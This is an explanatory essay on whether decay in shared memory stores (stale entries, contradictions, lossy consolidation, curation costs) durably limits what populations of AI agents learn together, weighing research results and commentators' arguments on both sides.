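# Whether shared-memory decay durably limits the collective learning of AI agent populations

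## How AI agents learn through a shared store, and how the store decays

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model picks an action, such as a search or a command, receives the result and picks the next action. Companies now run many agents at once, often copies of one model. An *agent population* is a set of many agents that work at the same time or in succession and can share what they learn. They usually do so through a *shared memory store*, a collection of text, records or skills kept outside the models. Many agents read from the store, and agents also write to it. Each item in the store is an *entry*.

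Some entries in a shared store go out of date, some contradict each other, some were wrong from the start, and some lose their meaning when another agent shortens them. *Memory decay* is the resulting loss of the store's usefulness. Human organizations have the same problem with their handbooks and files. Some people think decay will keep slowing collective learning in AI populations, as it has in organizations. Others think it can be solved with better tools and *curation agents*, which are AI agents whose whole job is to maintain the store.

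How much more capable an AI population can become than its individual members depends partly on how much repeated work its shared store continues to save. If a thousand copies of a model each spend an hour finding out the same thing, the population spends a thousand hours on one fact. If the first copy writes the fact down and the others can rely on the note, the population spends one hour plus some reading time.

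### Why an agent forgets

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. Using the model doesn't change them. Developers can change them with further training, but not quickly. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives this as the reason agents need a memory outside the model.

While an agent works, what it has seen so far sits in its context, the text that the model reads before each step. A new session normally starts without that text. According to *Using agent memory*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, an agent loses whatever state it has built up when its session ends. An agent that learned its way around a company's database in a morning session would therefore have to learn it again in an afternoon session.

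A store keeps the lesson as text, which the program can put into the context of a later session without changing the model's weights. Every agent with access to the store can read the lesson, including those that didn't write it. In Anthropic's version, a store is a directory of up to 10,000 text documents. A developer can attach it to many sessions, and the agents read and edit it with ordinary file tools.

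### The learning cycle

Suppose a wholesaler runs several hundred agents that prepare invoices, answer customers and write sales reports. They all need to look up the price a particular customer has agreed to pay, but nobody has documented which database field holds it.

The cycle starts when an agent learns something while doing a task. For example, an agent preparing an invoice tries the field `list_price`, gets a total that does not match last month's invoice, and then finds the agreed price in `cust_price`. The program keeps a *raw record* of the session, which is the unedited log of what the agent saw and did, called a trajectory or an episode in papers. The agent uses this record to write an entry: "Customer prices are in `cust_price`, not `list_price`." A well-designed system also stores the entry's *provenance*, meaning its source, author, date and supporting evidence.

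The next step is curation, which means checking, merging, correcting and deleting entries. This includes *consolidation*, or rewriting many raw records or entries into fewer, more general lessons. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a product that does this. It takes an existing store and up to 100 transcripts of past sessions and produces a second store, with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. The first store is left unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one.

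Some days later, another agent has to write a sales report. It searches the store, usually with a method that turns texts into lists of numbers and returns the entries whose numbers are closest to the query's. The search adds the entry about prices to the agent's context, and the agent goes straight to `cust_price`. Its session leaves a new raw record, and the cycle repeats.

Kim, He and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, tested a cycle of this kind on a mixed population, with 35 to 37 agents contributing to a store and 34 reading from it. They started from the premise that most systems throw raw records away after one use or leave them with the agent that made them, so new agents have to rediscover old solutions. Their store keeps the raw records in five-step pieces, each filed under the situation that came just before it: the task, the previous five steps and what the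 agent had in front of it. An agent in the middle of a task can look up its current situation and get back the next five steps that worked for another agent in a similar situation.

On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, the same agents solved 47% of the tasks without any store (the *no-memory baseline*) and 55% with it. Success rose to 64% when Kim and colleagues added a ranking program, trained on cases where they had measured whether a retrieved piece raised or lowered the reader's score. Readers gained from the records of both weaker and stronger agents. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, success rose only from 18% to 20%, or about two more of the 88 test tasks. As the store grew, success rose steadily on ALFWorld, but on WebArena it dipped when the store was at half its full size and then recovered.

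This is decent evidence that agents can use one another's experience, but weaker evidence that a population can build up its own. Kim and colleagues loaded 85,615 of the 86,833 ALFWorld pieces before the population began to add any, although the WebArena store more than doubled during the experiment. They also stored only successful runs and used test environments that do not change, so the store had little chance to decay.

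### How an entry goes bad

In spring, the wholesaler's engineers move agreed prices to a new database field, `contract_price`, and nobody tells the agents. The old field, `cust_price`, stays in place with its old values for archived orders. This kind of change in the world a store describes is called *drift*. It has turned the note about `cust_price` into a *stale entry*, one that was true when the agent wrote it but has since become false. A query that follows the note still works, but it returns last year's price. If the engineers had deleted the old field, the query would have failed and the agent would have looked for the new one.

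A second agent then comes across the new field and writes, "Customer prices are in `contract_price`." The store now holds a contradiction, and an agent that retrieves both notes has to choose between them. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) calls this contradiction persistence and attributes it to stores that only add entries and have no rule for replacing an old one with a new one. Preferring the newer note helps in the wholesaler's case, but not always. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), points out that a recent guess should not override an older decision that somebody approved.

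Automatic cleanup can even keep the wrong note in the store. Margalit and colleagues tested their own commercial memory service and found that its near-duplicate filter could reject a contradicting entry before it reached the component that resolves contradictions. Such a filter seems likely to treat two notes about customer prices as duplicates if they differ in one field name.

Meanwhile, a curator consolidates the old price note with notes on `cust_address` and `cust_phone` into a general lesson: "Fields that begin with `cust_` hold a customer's current details." The lesson is a sensible guess from the three notes, but it is wrong because the price note was stale. If someone later deletes the note about `cust_price`, the lesson remains, and unless the curator recorded which notes it came from, nothing connects the two. AAIF likewise notes that deleting an original does not affect the summaries,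 profiles and caches that systems have already derived from it.

Rewriting can also damage good entries. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for memory systems, gives as its simplest example "I am deathly allergic to peanuts", which a summary may shorten to "allergic to peanuts". One of the tests gives the system a conditional rule, such as that a character draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. The system must then say whether he would draw one after meditating. A system that stored "draws elaborate maps" without the condition will answer yes.

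The last kind of decay comes from entries that are wrong from the start, so it can happen without drift or rewriting. Suppose the first agent had been working on the invoice of a new customer with no discount, for whom `list_price` and `cust_price` hold the same number. It would have used `list_price`, produced a correct invoice and recorded the wrong field as the right one. Such mistakes are hard to avoid, according to *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), because a raw record typically has a single label, success or failure. The label does not show which of the record's many actions caused the result, so whoever draws a lesson from the record has to guess.

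Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures, under five memory systems, on tasks that the agent had solved in three out of three attempts without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a run that had no memory, and traced 52% of the failures to a memory entry that the agent had followed. The entry was wrong in 70 cases. In 41 it was valid but the agent applied it where it did not hold, in 45 the agent misused it, and in 28 the agent followed it although the memory held a better one. Only the 70 wrong entries are clearly decay, since the agent was at least partly at fault in the other 114 cases. The remaining 171 failures had no visible link to memory, which is not surprising because agents vary from one attempt to the next anyway. The memories were freshly built and the environments were benchmarks, so drift probably did not cause these failures.

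### Poor search and clashing writes

Agents can also fail to find what they need in a store whose entries are all true. Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, kept the evidence for each question in the store, unchanged, and added up to 400 irrelevant sessions around it. With one memory system, HippoRAG, the share of questions that agents answered correctly within two searches fell by 16 to 20 percentage points. With another, LiCoMemory, the share barely fell for the two larger of the three models tested. Skill libraries show a similar pattern. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent picked the right skill 96 to 98% of the time from a flat list of 16 to 32, and 64% of the time from a list of 256. Sorting the skills into a hierarchy delayed the drop. These search failures get worse as a store grows, and decay adds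 to them by filling the store with useless entries. But even a perfect search engine would still return stale entries, such as the note about `cust_price`.

Clashes between simultaneous writes are another separate problem. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, recorded a clash on a live cluster of servers. One agent was repairing services that ran a faulty version of their software while another was setting up a trial copy of one of those services. The second agent read the version a few seconds before the first repaired it, so the copy was faulty too. Both agents reported success, and neither had reasoned wrongly. More simply, agents can overwrite each other's work. *S-Bus* (2026) reports an experiment in which four agents wrote to the same item at once under a rule that the last write wins, and earlier writes disappeared without warning in all 20 trials.

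Database engineers have worked on this for decades, and some of their remedies apply here. Anthropic's stores, for instance, have an optional check that accepts an update only if the document still matches the version the agent read. This protects a correct note from an accidental overwrite, but it doesn't help with the wholesaler's renamed field, which would have made the note stale even if a single agent had written everything.

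### A shared store on the market

Shared stores are now in use outside the laboratory. In August 2026 the Chinese technology company Tencent released a test version of Team Memory, which gives all of a team's agents one common store. It holds past conversations, a wiki made from the team's documents, a map of the team's code, and skills. Tencent Cloud's press release *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026) gives the example of a finished troubleshooting session, which the system turns into a skill that other agents can reuse on similar faults. Each item has an owner, a version, a status and a usage history. New items start out private, and the owner can then share them with the whole team, chosen users or roles, or one particular agent.

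Team Memory's documentation covers who may read what fairly fully, but it covers what happens when an item is wrong less well. Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, found no process in the documentation for correcting or expiring a fact that other agents had already reused, or for settling disagreements between two agents' memories. Software developers raised the same worry within hours of the launch. They argued that a wrong note in a private memory misleads one agent's user, whereas a wrong note in a shared memory reaches people who never saw the session that produced it.

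### What "limits" and "durably" mean

Nobody seriously disputes that stores decay. Anthropic's documentation warns that over many sessions a store "accumulates duplicates, contradictions, and stale entries". The open question is how much this matters in the long run. People who say decay "limits" collective learning can mean three different things.

The claim that decay limits collective learning can be read in three ways. Decay may be a *temporary fault* that will hardly matter once later products have a way to correct shared facts, which the first ones lack. It may instead require *permanent upkeep*, where checking and correcting entries always takes a share of the population's labour but the stock of usable knowledge keeps growing. Anthropic's dreams are a small example, since the company charges for them at its normal rates and the bill rises roughly in line with the number and length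 of the sessions they cover. On the strongest reading, decay sets a *ceiling*, where the usable stock stops growing however long the agents work, because entries go bad as fast as the population can add or repair them.

A limit is *durable* if better models, more curators and better tools do not remove it. Memory decay could be a durable limit in two ways. It could keep requiring maintenance, which a population could easily sustain if the work took a small share of its labour. It could also put a ceiling on what agents learn together, but if doubling the number of curators raised that ceiling every time, the ceiling would come from a shortage of curators and would not be durable.

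In this example, some kinds of decay look more persistent than others. The agents themselves cause the mistaken entries, bad summaries and many of the contradictions, so better agents could presumably produce fewer of them. But entries will still go stale however good the agents become, because the wholesaler's engineers will keep changing the database, and some agent will have to spend time finding out what changed.

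## The case that decay is a lasting brake

The argument that decay will permanently limit collective learning in AI populations rests on five premises. The world changes without notice, so true entries become false. Written lessons often omit the conditions under which they held. Curators are models with the same blind spots as the agents whose entries they check. Only checking an entry against the world can show that it is false, and such checks are slow or expensive. Finally, human organizations had strong reasons to solve the problem and did not.

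This argument combines premises from papers on agent memory, the mathematics of learning in a changing world, and essays about what current models lack. No single author makes all of it. Some of the premises are likely to stay true longer than others. A premise supports the claim that the limit is durable only if it holds for any learner, however capable. Only two clearly do, the premise that change comes unannounced and the premise that contact takes resources.

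### Unannounced change

When the wholesaler's engineers moved the agreed prices to a new field, nothing visible to the agents changed, so the old note would have misled a much better model too.

Today's models also miss changes that do leave a trace. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark with 400 scenarios, tests whether a model notices when new information invalidates a memory without explicitly referring to that memory. For instance, a message that the wholesaler has moved its warehouse casts doubt on every note about delivery times. Models that recognized an outdated memory did not always act on the new information, and they tended to go along with questions that assumed the old information was still true. They had particular trouble when one change invalidated a chain of other memories. A system that checked for such conflicts when it wrote new memories did substantially better, so this part of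 the problem is probably temporary.

In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014), Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi proved a limit on learning when rewards keep changing. In their model, a gambler repeatedly chooses among several slot machines and sees only the payouts of the machines played. The gambler's regret is the gap between these winnings and those of an ideal player who always knows which machine is currently best. If the average payouts never change, a good strategy makes the regret per round shrink towards zero. But if the total amount of change grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so does the worst-case total regret, whatever the strategy. The gambler also has to decide how much to forget, because a longer history gives a steadier estimate but may include results that no longer reflect current payouts.

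Their earlier paper, *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (2013), proves the same limit for a related class of problems. It also shows that a learner can avoid this limit if the total change grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In that case, a strategy that regularly discards what it has learned and starts again can bring the average loss down to zero.

These proofs strongly support a durable limit, but the limit is a steady loss rather than a ceiling. The gambler can keep winning money, but less than an all-knowing player would. The proofs also assume that the learner finds out about changes only through its own results, whereas the wholesaler's engineers could send the agents a message when something changes.

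### What writing leaves out

An agent that writes "Customer prices are in `cust_price`" does not add "as long as the engineers don't change the price fields". The agent has never seen that condition fail, so it has no reason to think of it. Better models would think of more conditions, but no writer can list them all.

Consolidation then removes some of the conditions that the writer did include. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found this in experiments where agents' scores rose and then fell as the agents kept rewriting their notes. In one case, lessons that had lost their conditions misled an agent that had to clean an object before putting it down, a step that similar pick-and-place tasks do not require. The paper calls continuously updated text memory "a fragile mechanism", but it limits this claim to current models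 and leaves open the possibility that later ones will consolidate well. One of its points would still apply to those later models. Keeping raw records avoids the damage for now, but the records grow without bound and are hard to combine, so a population that runs long enough has to generalize at some point.

In a June 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Dwarkesh Patel wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an optimization he had worked out with it because the session summary had left out the reason for the change. He expected summaries to be even more brittle outside software, where less of the work is text.

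People lose the same kind of knowledge. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) describes a team that keeps all of a departing colleague's files but no longer understands which ones matter for which decision. Six months later, someone assembles a plan from those files and gets two critical dependencies wrong. Scholars call this kind of understanding tacit knowledge, a term Collins (1974) used in *The TEA Set* to analyze scientific networks. Tacit knowledge can be made explicit, though. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) presents an economic model in which powerful AI writes down local knowledge that only the people on the spot used to have. If AI can do that well, written lessons will lose less than they do today.

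### Patel's saxophone students

Patel's later essay, *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website in August 2026, makes a more basic complaint about notes. In its example, a student who has never touched a saxophone tries to play one, writes down what she learned and leaves. The next beginner reads the notes before trying. Patel argues that even an infinite line of such students could never write a text that lets a newcomer play well on the first attempt, because at some point the experience has to build up in a brain.

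In this comparison, each student is a new session of a model, the notes are the entries in a store, and the brain is the model's weights. Every session starts with the same weights, so each student is a beginner at their first lesson, however long the notes have become. Patel concludes that AIs will not do whole jobs as competently as people while they can only pass text files from one session to the next.

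The students' notes may all be true, current and easy to find, so the comparison points to a limit on what text can carry rather than to decay. Even a perfectly maintained store would have this limit. It is severe for skills that people learn by practice and much milder for facts. An agent that reads "Customer prices are in `contract_price`" can use the note immediately. A store can also hold programs, which an agent can run even if it could not have written them.

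Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a related argument in the discussion under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He predicts that a language model trained on text with all linear algebra removed could not answer hard questions that go beyond the linear algebra textbooks placed in its context. Each sentence in those books connects concepts the model lacks, and some of these depend on others, as eigenvectors depend on matrix multiplication. The model has to work all of them out in the fixed number of steps it takes to produce one piece of a word, and then it starts again with unchanged weights. He argues that the model's own notes would not help, because it would have to make sense of them in the same way as the textbooks.

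One commenter replied that a model could learn to write explanations suited to itself, try several and notice which work. Insights reached late in one step would then come back as text that the next step could take in quickly. Byrnes answered that no text could explain eigenvectors to such a model within a single step. Nobody had run the experiment at the time, so the question was open. Even if Byrnes is right, most workplace lessons use concepts that models already have.

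Neither argument gives much support to the view that AI populations cannot learn collectively. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expects that within a decade or two there will be billions of AIs that can "copy and merge all their learnings". He expects diminishing returns; for example, the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal on the job, and the next thousand less. The 2026 essay adds that merging many separately updated sets of weights into one model may be harder than updating one user's copy, but that "in due time that too will be solved".

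People disagree about how soon models will learn on the job. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that the lack of this ability is a major bottleneck, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, replied with even odds by the end of 2028. On either date, the limits of notes would be temporary. Drift would remain a problem, because weights that encode last year's prices are also out of date, and replacing one fact in a set of weights is harder than replacing one note.

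### Curators with the writers' blind spots

Zhang and colleagues point out that in many memory systems, the same model writes the lessons and judges whether they are good. Having a different model curate the lessons may not help much. In a 2026 essay, Patel counts fewer than five prominent AI minds and says they are all quite similar because developers trained them on roughly the same data.

Similarity between curators matters because a second check helps only if its result can differ from the first. Suppose a curator misses one wrong entry in ten. A second curator with unrelated blind spots would miss a tenth of those, leaving one in a hundred. A copy of the first curator would catch some random slips but would miss the same entries in their shared blind spots.

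This premise describes the present market more than learning itself. Patel expects AIs to become more diverse once they learn from different experience, and a company worried about shared blind spots can already pair models from different developers. Still, some errors would get past any number of diverse curators. For example, the agent that used `list_price` for a new customer without a discount got a correct invoice, so a curator reading the record of that session would find a sensible step and a correct result. The store doesn't contain the evidence that the entry is wrong, so someone has to get it from elsewhere.

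### The price of checking

In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) calculated the minimum effort this takes. Their agents face a stream of different types of problems and can either work out an answer step by step or recall it from memory in one step. Occasionally the facts behind one type of problem change, and the agents must re-establish whether they can trust the memory for that type. They check a random share of its answers, and each check reveals only whether the answer was right. A policy is safe if, in any period between two changes, the chance that agents following it start to trust a bad memory is at most δ, for example 5%.

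Under a safe policy, agents need roughly ln(1/δ)/KL checks before they trust a memory. Here δ is the accepted risk of trusting a bad memory, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how well a single check separates good memories from bad ones. If a good memory is right 95% of the time and a bad one 75%, agents need about 21 checks at δ = 0.05. If they check one answer in ten, that takes about 210 uses. A population that meets the problem a hundred times a day reaches 210 uses in about two days, while one that meets it once a week needs four years. If the facts change once a year on average, the slower population could use the memory only about 2% of the time.

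Adding this up over all types of problem gives the smallest share of queries that a safe population must still work out step by step:

F = Σ πᵢ (1 − e^(−Θ/πᵢ)), where Θ = ν ln(1/δ) / (p · KL)

Here πᵢ is the share of queries of type i, ν is the rate at which each type's underlying facts change, and p is the share of answers that the agents check. As δ becomes small, no safe policy can do better than F, even if someone announces every change. The bound also holds for more capable models, because the limiting factor is evidence.

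However, the result limits how much a population can safely reuse, not how much usable knowledge it can accumulate. This limit also becomes less severe as the population grows. The formula measures time in queries, so when a population does twice as much of the same work, there are half as many changes per query and Θ halves. The share in F falls more slowly, and if demand for problem types falls with the square of their popularity rank, halving that share takes about four times as much work. The bound also assumes that agents learn only from checks on the problems that happen to come up, but agents that invented their own test cases could collect evidence faster.

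This standard of safety is also strict. Zhou and colleagues ran one of their tests on real changes to facts in Wikidata, a public database. For the median type of question, 3.3% of answers changed in a year. Policies that only counted each memory's successes and failures relied on far more bad memories than the safe policy did. Their accuracy was still 3.5 percentage points higher, because using a slightly stale memory was often better than working out the answer afresh. Where the world changes slowly and mistakes do little harm, a population may do best to tolerate some decay.

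### What organizations failed to solve

The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, had strong reasons to preserve its knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in warheads. But by the time it decided to resume production in 2000, it had lost almost all of that knowledge, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. Most of the people involved in the original production were gone, so their successors had to reconstruct the process from historical records. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes a government audit that blamed the loss on how few records the agency had kept.

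According to the same source, the agency later solved all the production problems, and the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old. The case shows that an organization can forget something vital and then recover, at some expense.

How relevant the agency's case is to AI depends on why the agency forgot. Its experts retired, and they had written little down. An AI population can automatically keep a raw record of every session, and its agents do not retire, although developers do withdraw old models. If organizations forget mainly for such human reasons, their failure is weak evidence about AI populations. It is strong evidence if they forget mainly because the world changes without notice and checking what they know takes a lot of work. Researchers have measured how fast firms forget, but the rate alone does not reveal the cause.

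### Who defends a permanent ceiling

Nobody prominent seems to have argued in print that decay of shared memory permanently limits what AI populations can learn. The claim is mostly an inference from human organizations.

The economist Robin Hanson comes closest to making this case, in the Overcoming Bias post *More Than Death, Fear Decay*. Hanson argues that complex systems which keep adapting, such as firms, legal systems and large programs, tend to rot, and that nobody knows how to prevent this without using too many resources. Hanson thinks people who imagine a superintelligence that improves itself forever have not thought enough about rot. But the post makes an exception for generalist species, which have kept their ability to adapt over eons, probably because evolution has continually put large resources into preventing rot. That would make decay a permanent drain on resources, which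 is a weaker claim than saying it caps improvement.

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire objected that old software such as the Linux kernel and the Apache web server has become more flexible after decades of patching. In another Overcoming Bias post, *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson replied that such systems last because their core design still suits the problem. He thus separated a system's architecture from its content, which people can change without disturbing the rest. He defended the general claim again in the podcast episode *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025).

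By that distinction, most of a shared memory store looks like content. A curator can replace the note about `cust_price` without changing anything else. General lessons are closer to architecture when curators have built them from many entries and other lessons now depend on them. If Hanson's rot occurs in AI populations, it will probably start with those lessons.

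## The case that decay is a solvable engineering problem

People who expect engineers to solve memory decay agree that shared memory stores deteriorate. They think organizations let their handbooks deteriorate because upkeep is dull and competes with everyone's real job. AI would remove that reason, because a company can run as many curation agents as it can afford and give them no other work.

As with the opposing case, no single author makes the whole argument. Its best-known source is about one person's notes.

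### Karpathy's wiki

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes in *LLM Wiki* (2026) that people abandon wikis because the work of maintaining them grows faster than their value. Language models don't get bored or forget to update a cross-reference, and they can edit 15 files in one pass. Karpathy argues that if a model does the upkeep, "the cost of maintenance is near zero".

Most systems that answer questions from a person's documents search them again for each question. If an answer draws on five papers, the model must find and combine all five each time the question is asked. Karpathy's design has the model save the combined result and keep it current. The sources, such as articles and data files, sit in a folder that the model reads but never changes. A second folder holds the wiki, a set of linked text pages that the model writes and the person reads. A rule file specifies how the model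 should organize the pages and which steps it should follow.

When the person adds a source, which Karpathy calls "ingest", the model summarizes it, revises the 10 to 15 pages it may affect and notes where it contradicts them. To answer a query, the model reads an index, opens the relevant pages and can file a good answer as a new page. In the third operation, "lint" (a programmers' word for automatically checking code for faults), the model searches the wiki for contradictions, claims that newer sources have superseded, pages that nothing links to, and gaps that a web search could fill. A log records each operation.

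Karpathy proposed this mainly for personal use. The person chooses the sources, and Karpathy prefers to add them one at a time, read the summaries and check the updates. He mentions a company wiki fed by chat threads and meeting transcripts only as one possible use, perhaps with people reviewing the changes. A person who picks every source keeps out a lot of bad material and may notice when something has changed. An agent population like the wholesaler's is very different, because the agents write down their own conclusions, hundreds at a time, and no person reads them as they are written.

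Even personal wikis have needed some attention. In *An LLM wiki changed how I work*, the technology journalist Casey Newton describes one with more than 1,440 pages, built from his newsletter's archive and the news stories he saves each morning. He found it easily the most useful thing he had tried that year for his desk work, but it needs "more or less constant maintenance". Pages grow too long, scripts stop running, and he had a second model rewrite much of the system because the first one's prose was almost unreadable. Models can do most of this work, which fits Karpathy's claim, but Newton had to notice that it needed doing. The wiki saves him a lot of searching, but he still opens the original sources before he writes or goes on a podcast.

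Commenters on Karpathy's document worried about how much computation linting takes. A naive check for contradictions compares every page with every other, or about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 pages and 28 million for 7,500, the size of one commenter's collection. Another commenter checks only the pages that have changed since the last check, comparing each with the pages near it in the network of links. This takes fewer comparisons but can miss a contradiction between two old pages, so the commenter also runs an occasional full sweep. Serious contradictions stop that system until a person resolves them.

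### Copies that share everything

*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay that Dwarkesh Patel developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, goes much further. It describes a hypothetical Google run by a "mega-Sundar", an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. This central AI sends out specialized copies of itself and can use written summaries, direct edits to its weights, or latent representations (the patterns of numbers in which a model processes information) to reabsorb what they learn. People need years to teach one another a job because nobody can copy the contents of a brain. In the imagined firm, "every bit of tacit knowledge from millions of copies gets perfectly preserved".

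The essay assumes that artificial general intelligence already exists, meaning AI that can do basically anything a person can. Its opening note gives a 25% chance that the essay roughly describes how firms of such AIs will work. The essay also assumes that the copies all work towards the firm's goals. Patel's later complaint about the saxophone students is compatible with the essay, since two of the essay's three channels don't rely on written notes.

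Perfect transfer would prevent the loss of meaning that occurs when one agent shortens another's lesson, but it wouldn't stop entries from going stale. A million copies could receive "Customer prices are in `cust_price`" word for word, and all of them would be wrong after the engineers' change in spring. The essay partly allows for this. Drawing on the writer Gwern Branwen, it argues that a firm's internal planning needs a slower feedback loop from outside, such as profits and losses, to keep it in touch with reality.

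### The general argument

Decay may be solvable because upkeep is labour, and a company can copy AI labour. It could assign a hundred more curators to a neglected store the same day. It can apply one rule to every agent that writes to the store, and software can log and undo every change. Models also keep improving, which makes them better curators. If all of this holds, decay is a temporary fault, or at worst a running cost too small to matter, even without AGI or perfect transfer.

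Supporters can also argue that decay may still have some easy solutions, because researchers have put less effort into maintaining memory than into storing it. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a survey of 435 papers on continuously running agents, which found that the field concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing, repairing or discarding it.

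Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) presents experiments relevant to several steps of the argument. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes them in detail.

One experiment tested whether more curation produces a better store. Agents running Anthropic's Opus 5 model built a wiki from about 350,000 internal files of Stainless, a software company Anthropic had bought. Anthropic then scored answers to 25 questions about the files. Answers based only on the wiki met 13% of the grading criteria after two sessions of work on it and 48% after 128 sessions. Answers based on searching the original files met 53%, and answers based on both search and the wiki met 61% while using about 20,000 fewer tokens (pieces of words) per question.

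Extra labour improved the store, but with diminishing returns. Running 64 times as many sessions raised the score a little less than fourfold. Because the agents worked from a fixed collection of files, the experiment measured how well curators build a store, and keeping one current may be harder. Extra labour can also be wasted. In another test, the agents turned ten documents into a wiki 1.77 times their combined size.

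In a simulated company takeover, several agents wrote to one shared table of contract clauses, where they overwrote one another and left clauses out. A legal brief based on their wiki covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Anthropic then had Claude reflect on the failures, revise the instructions and rebuild the wiki. Under the new instructions, a single agent wrote the page for each contract and quoted the clauses word for word, and coverage improved. Revising shared instructions can change how every agent takes notes at once, which would be much harder for a manager to do with employees.

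Bad rules spread as easily as good ones. When Anthropic told two of its stronger models to record only their failures, both lost most of the benefit they had gotten from memory. Agents may also ignore a rule written only as text. According to 机器之心, the documentation for Claude Code warns that models follow long instruction files less closely. A program that rejects any entry without a source and a date would be more reliable than a written instruction.

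The evidence that better models make better curators is fairly strong. Anthropic had its models play the video game *Pokémon Red* with a folder for notes. After about 10,000 steps, the older Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge, the game's measure of progress. The much newer Fable 5 had nine files and four badges. Sonnet 3.7 had recorded every battle, item and character, so its notes kept going out of date. At one point it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move.

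Fable 5's notes contained plans and tested rules but left out anything the screen showed, such as the player's money and position. Leaving those facts out is a good defence against decay, because the notes then can't contain outdated versions of them. Fable 5 is also a better player in general, so judging its notes by the badges it won overstates how much they helped.

In a test with database questions, the models learned the correct answer after each question and could then write a note for later ones. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered lists of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 began to mark which facts it had checked, and Opus 5 wrote down rules and how it knew they were right. The next models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, did about as well as Opus 5 with memory, although they scored slightly higher without it. The gain from better note-taking seems to have levelled off, at least on this test.

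### The curator's tools

Engineers already have tools for each kind of decay.

| Tool | What it does | Decay it treats |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | Keeps every earlier text of an entry | Damage from rewriting or overwriting |
| Expiry dates | Remove or flag an entry after a set time | Stale entries |
| Provenance | Records an entry's source, author, date and evidence | Entries wrong from the start, and lessons that rest on them |
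| Replacement links | Mark a new entry as the successor of an old one | Contradictions |
| Scheduled review | Has a curator reread the store alongside raw records | Duplicates, contradictions and mistakes that the records expose |
| Pointers | Store where to look a fact up instead of the fact | Stale entries |

Version history is the most mature of these. According to Anthropic's documentation, every change in its stores creates a permanent version. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds that a log shows which agent and session an entry came from, and that developers can roll it back. If a summary has shortened "deathly allergic to peanuts" to "allergic to peanuts", developers can easily restore the original once somebody notices, but this does not reverse anything agents have already done because of the shortened entry.

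Expiry dates take little effort to apply because nobody has to read the entry. GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, deletes any remembered fact or preference that goes unused for 28 days, according to GitHub's documentation, and the clock may restart when Copilot successfully validates and uses it. But whether an entry gets used is a rough guide to whether it is true. Under this rule, the wholesaler would lose its note on the yearly stocktake about eleven months before anyone needed it again.

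Copilot also combines provenance with replacement. Each memory cites the places in the code that support it, and an agent checks them when it reads the memory. The agent can vote an outdated memory down and store a corrected one, according to *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, Microsoft's guide to a code editor that works with Copilot. GitHub (2026) had considered a separate service that would merge duplicates, resolve conflicts and expire old entries. It chose to start with checks at reading time because, at its scale, the service would have added a lot of engineering complexity and model costs and would still have needed a way to deal with later changes. This counts against the idea that upkeep takes almost no effort or money, at least for a company with as many users as GitHub.

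Pointers avoid the problem by directing an agent to the maintained source of a fact instead of storing a copy. Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?* gives the example of an engineering lead who tells an agent that the Atlas project will be finished on December 15. The official planning system later moves the date to November 18, but the agent keeps answering "December 15". In Microsoft's solution, the agent remembers how the lead likes reports to look, but deletes its copy of the date and fetches it from the planning system each time. This works well when such a system exists and somebody keeps it up to date.

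Scheduled review is the closest to a full-time curator. Researchers at the AI company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that models use the idle time between interactions to reorganize what they know, which they called sleep-time compute. Anthropic's dreams, launched in May 2026, apply a similar idea to a memory store. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes them as a way to find patterns that no single agent can see, such as mistakes that many agents repeat. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, reported that completion rates in its own tests rose about sixfold with dreams. The announcement doesn't give the starting rate or the age of the store, so the result is weak evidence about decay.

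In a clearer case from the *Pokémon* experiment, Claude had wrongly noted that a landmark building stood east of a mountain, so it believed it had already crossed the mountain. It fell down the same one-way slope three times and never reached the next city. Anthropic then ran a dream, which compared those same notes with the session records and corrected the error. With the new notes, Claude crossed the mountain and reached the city.

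### Learning in the weights

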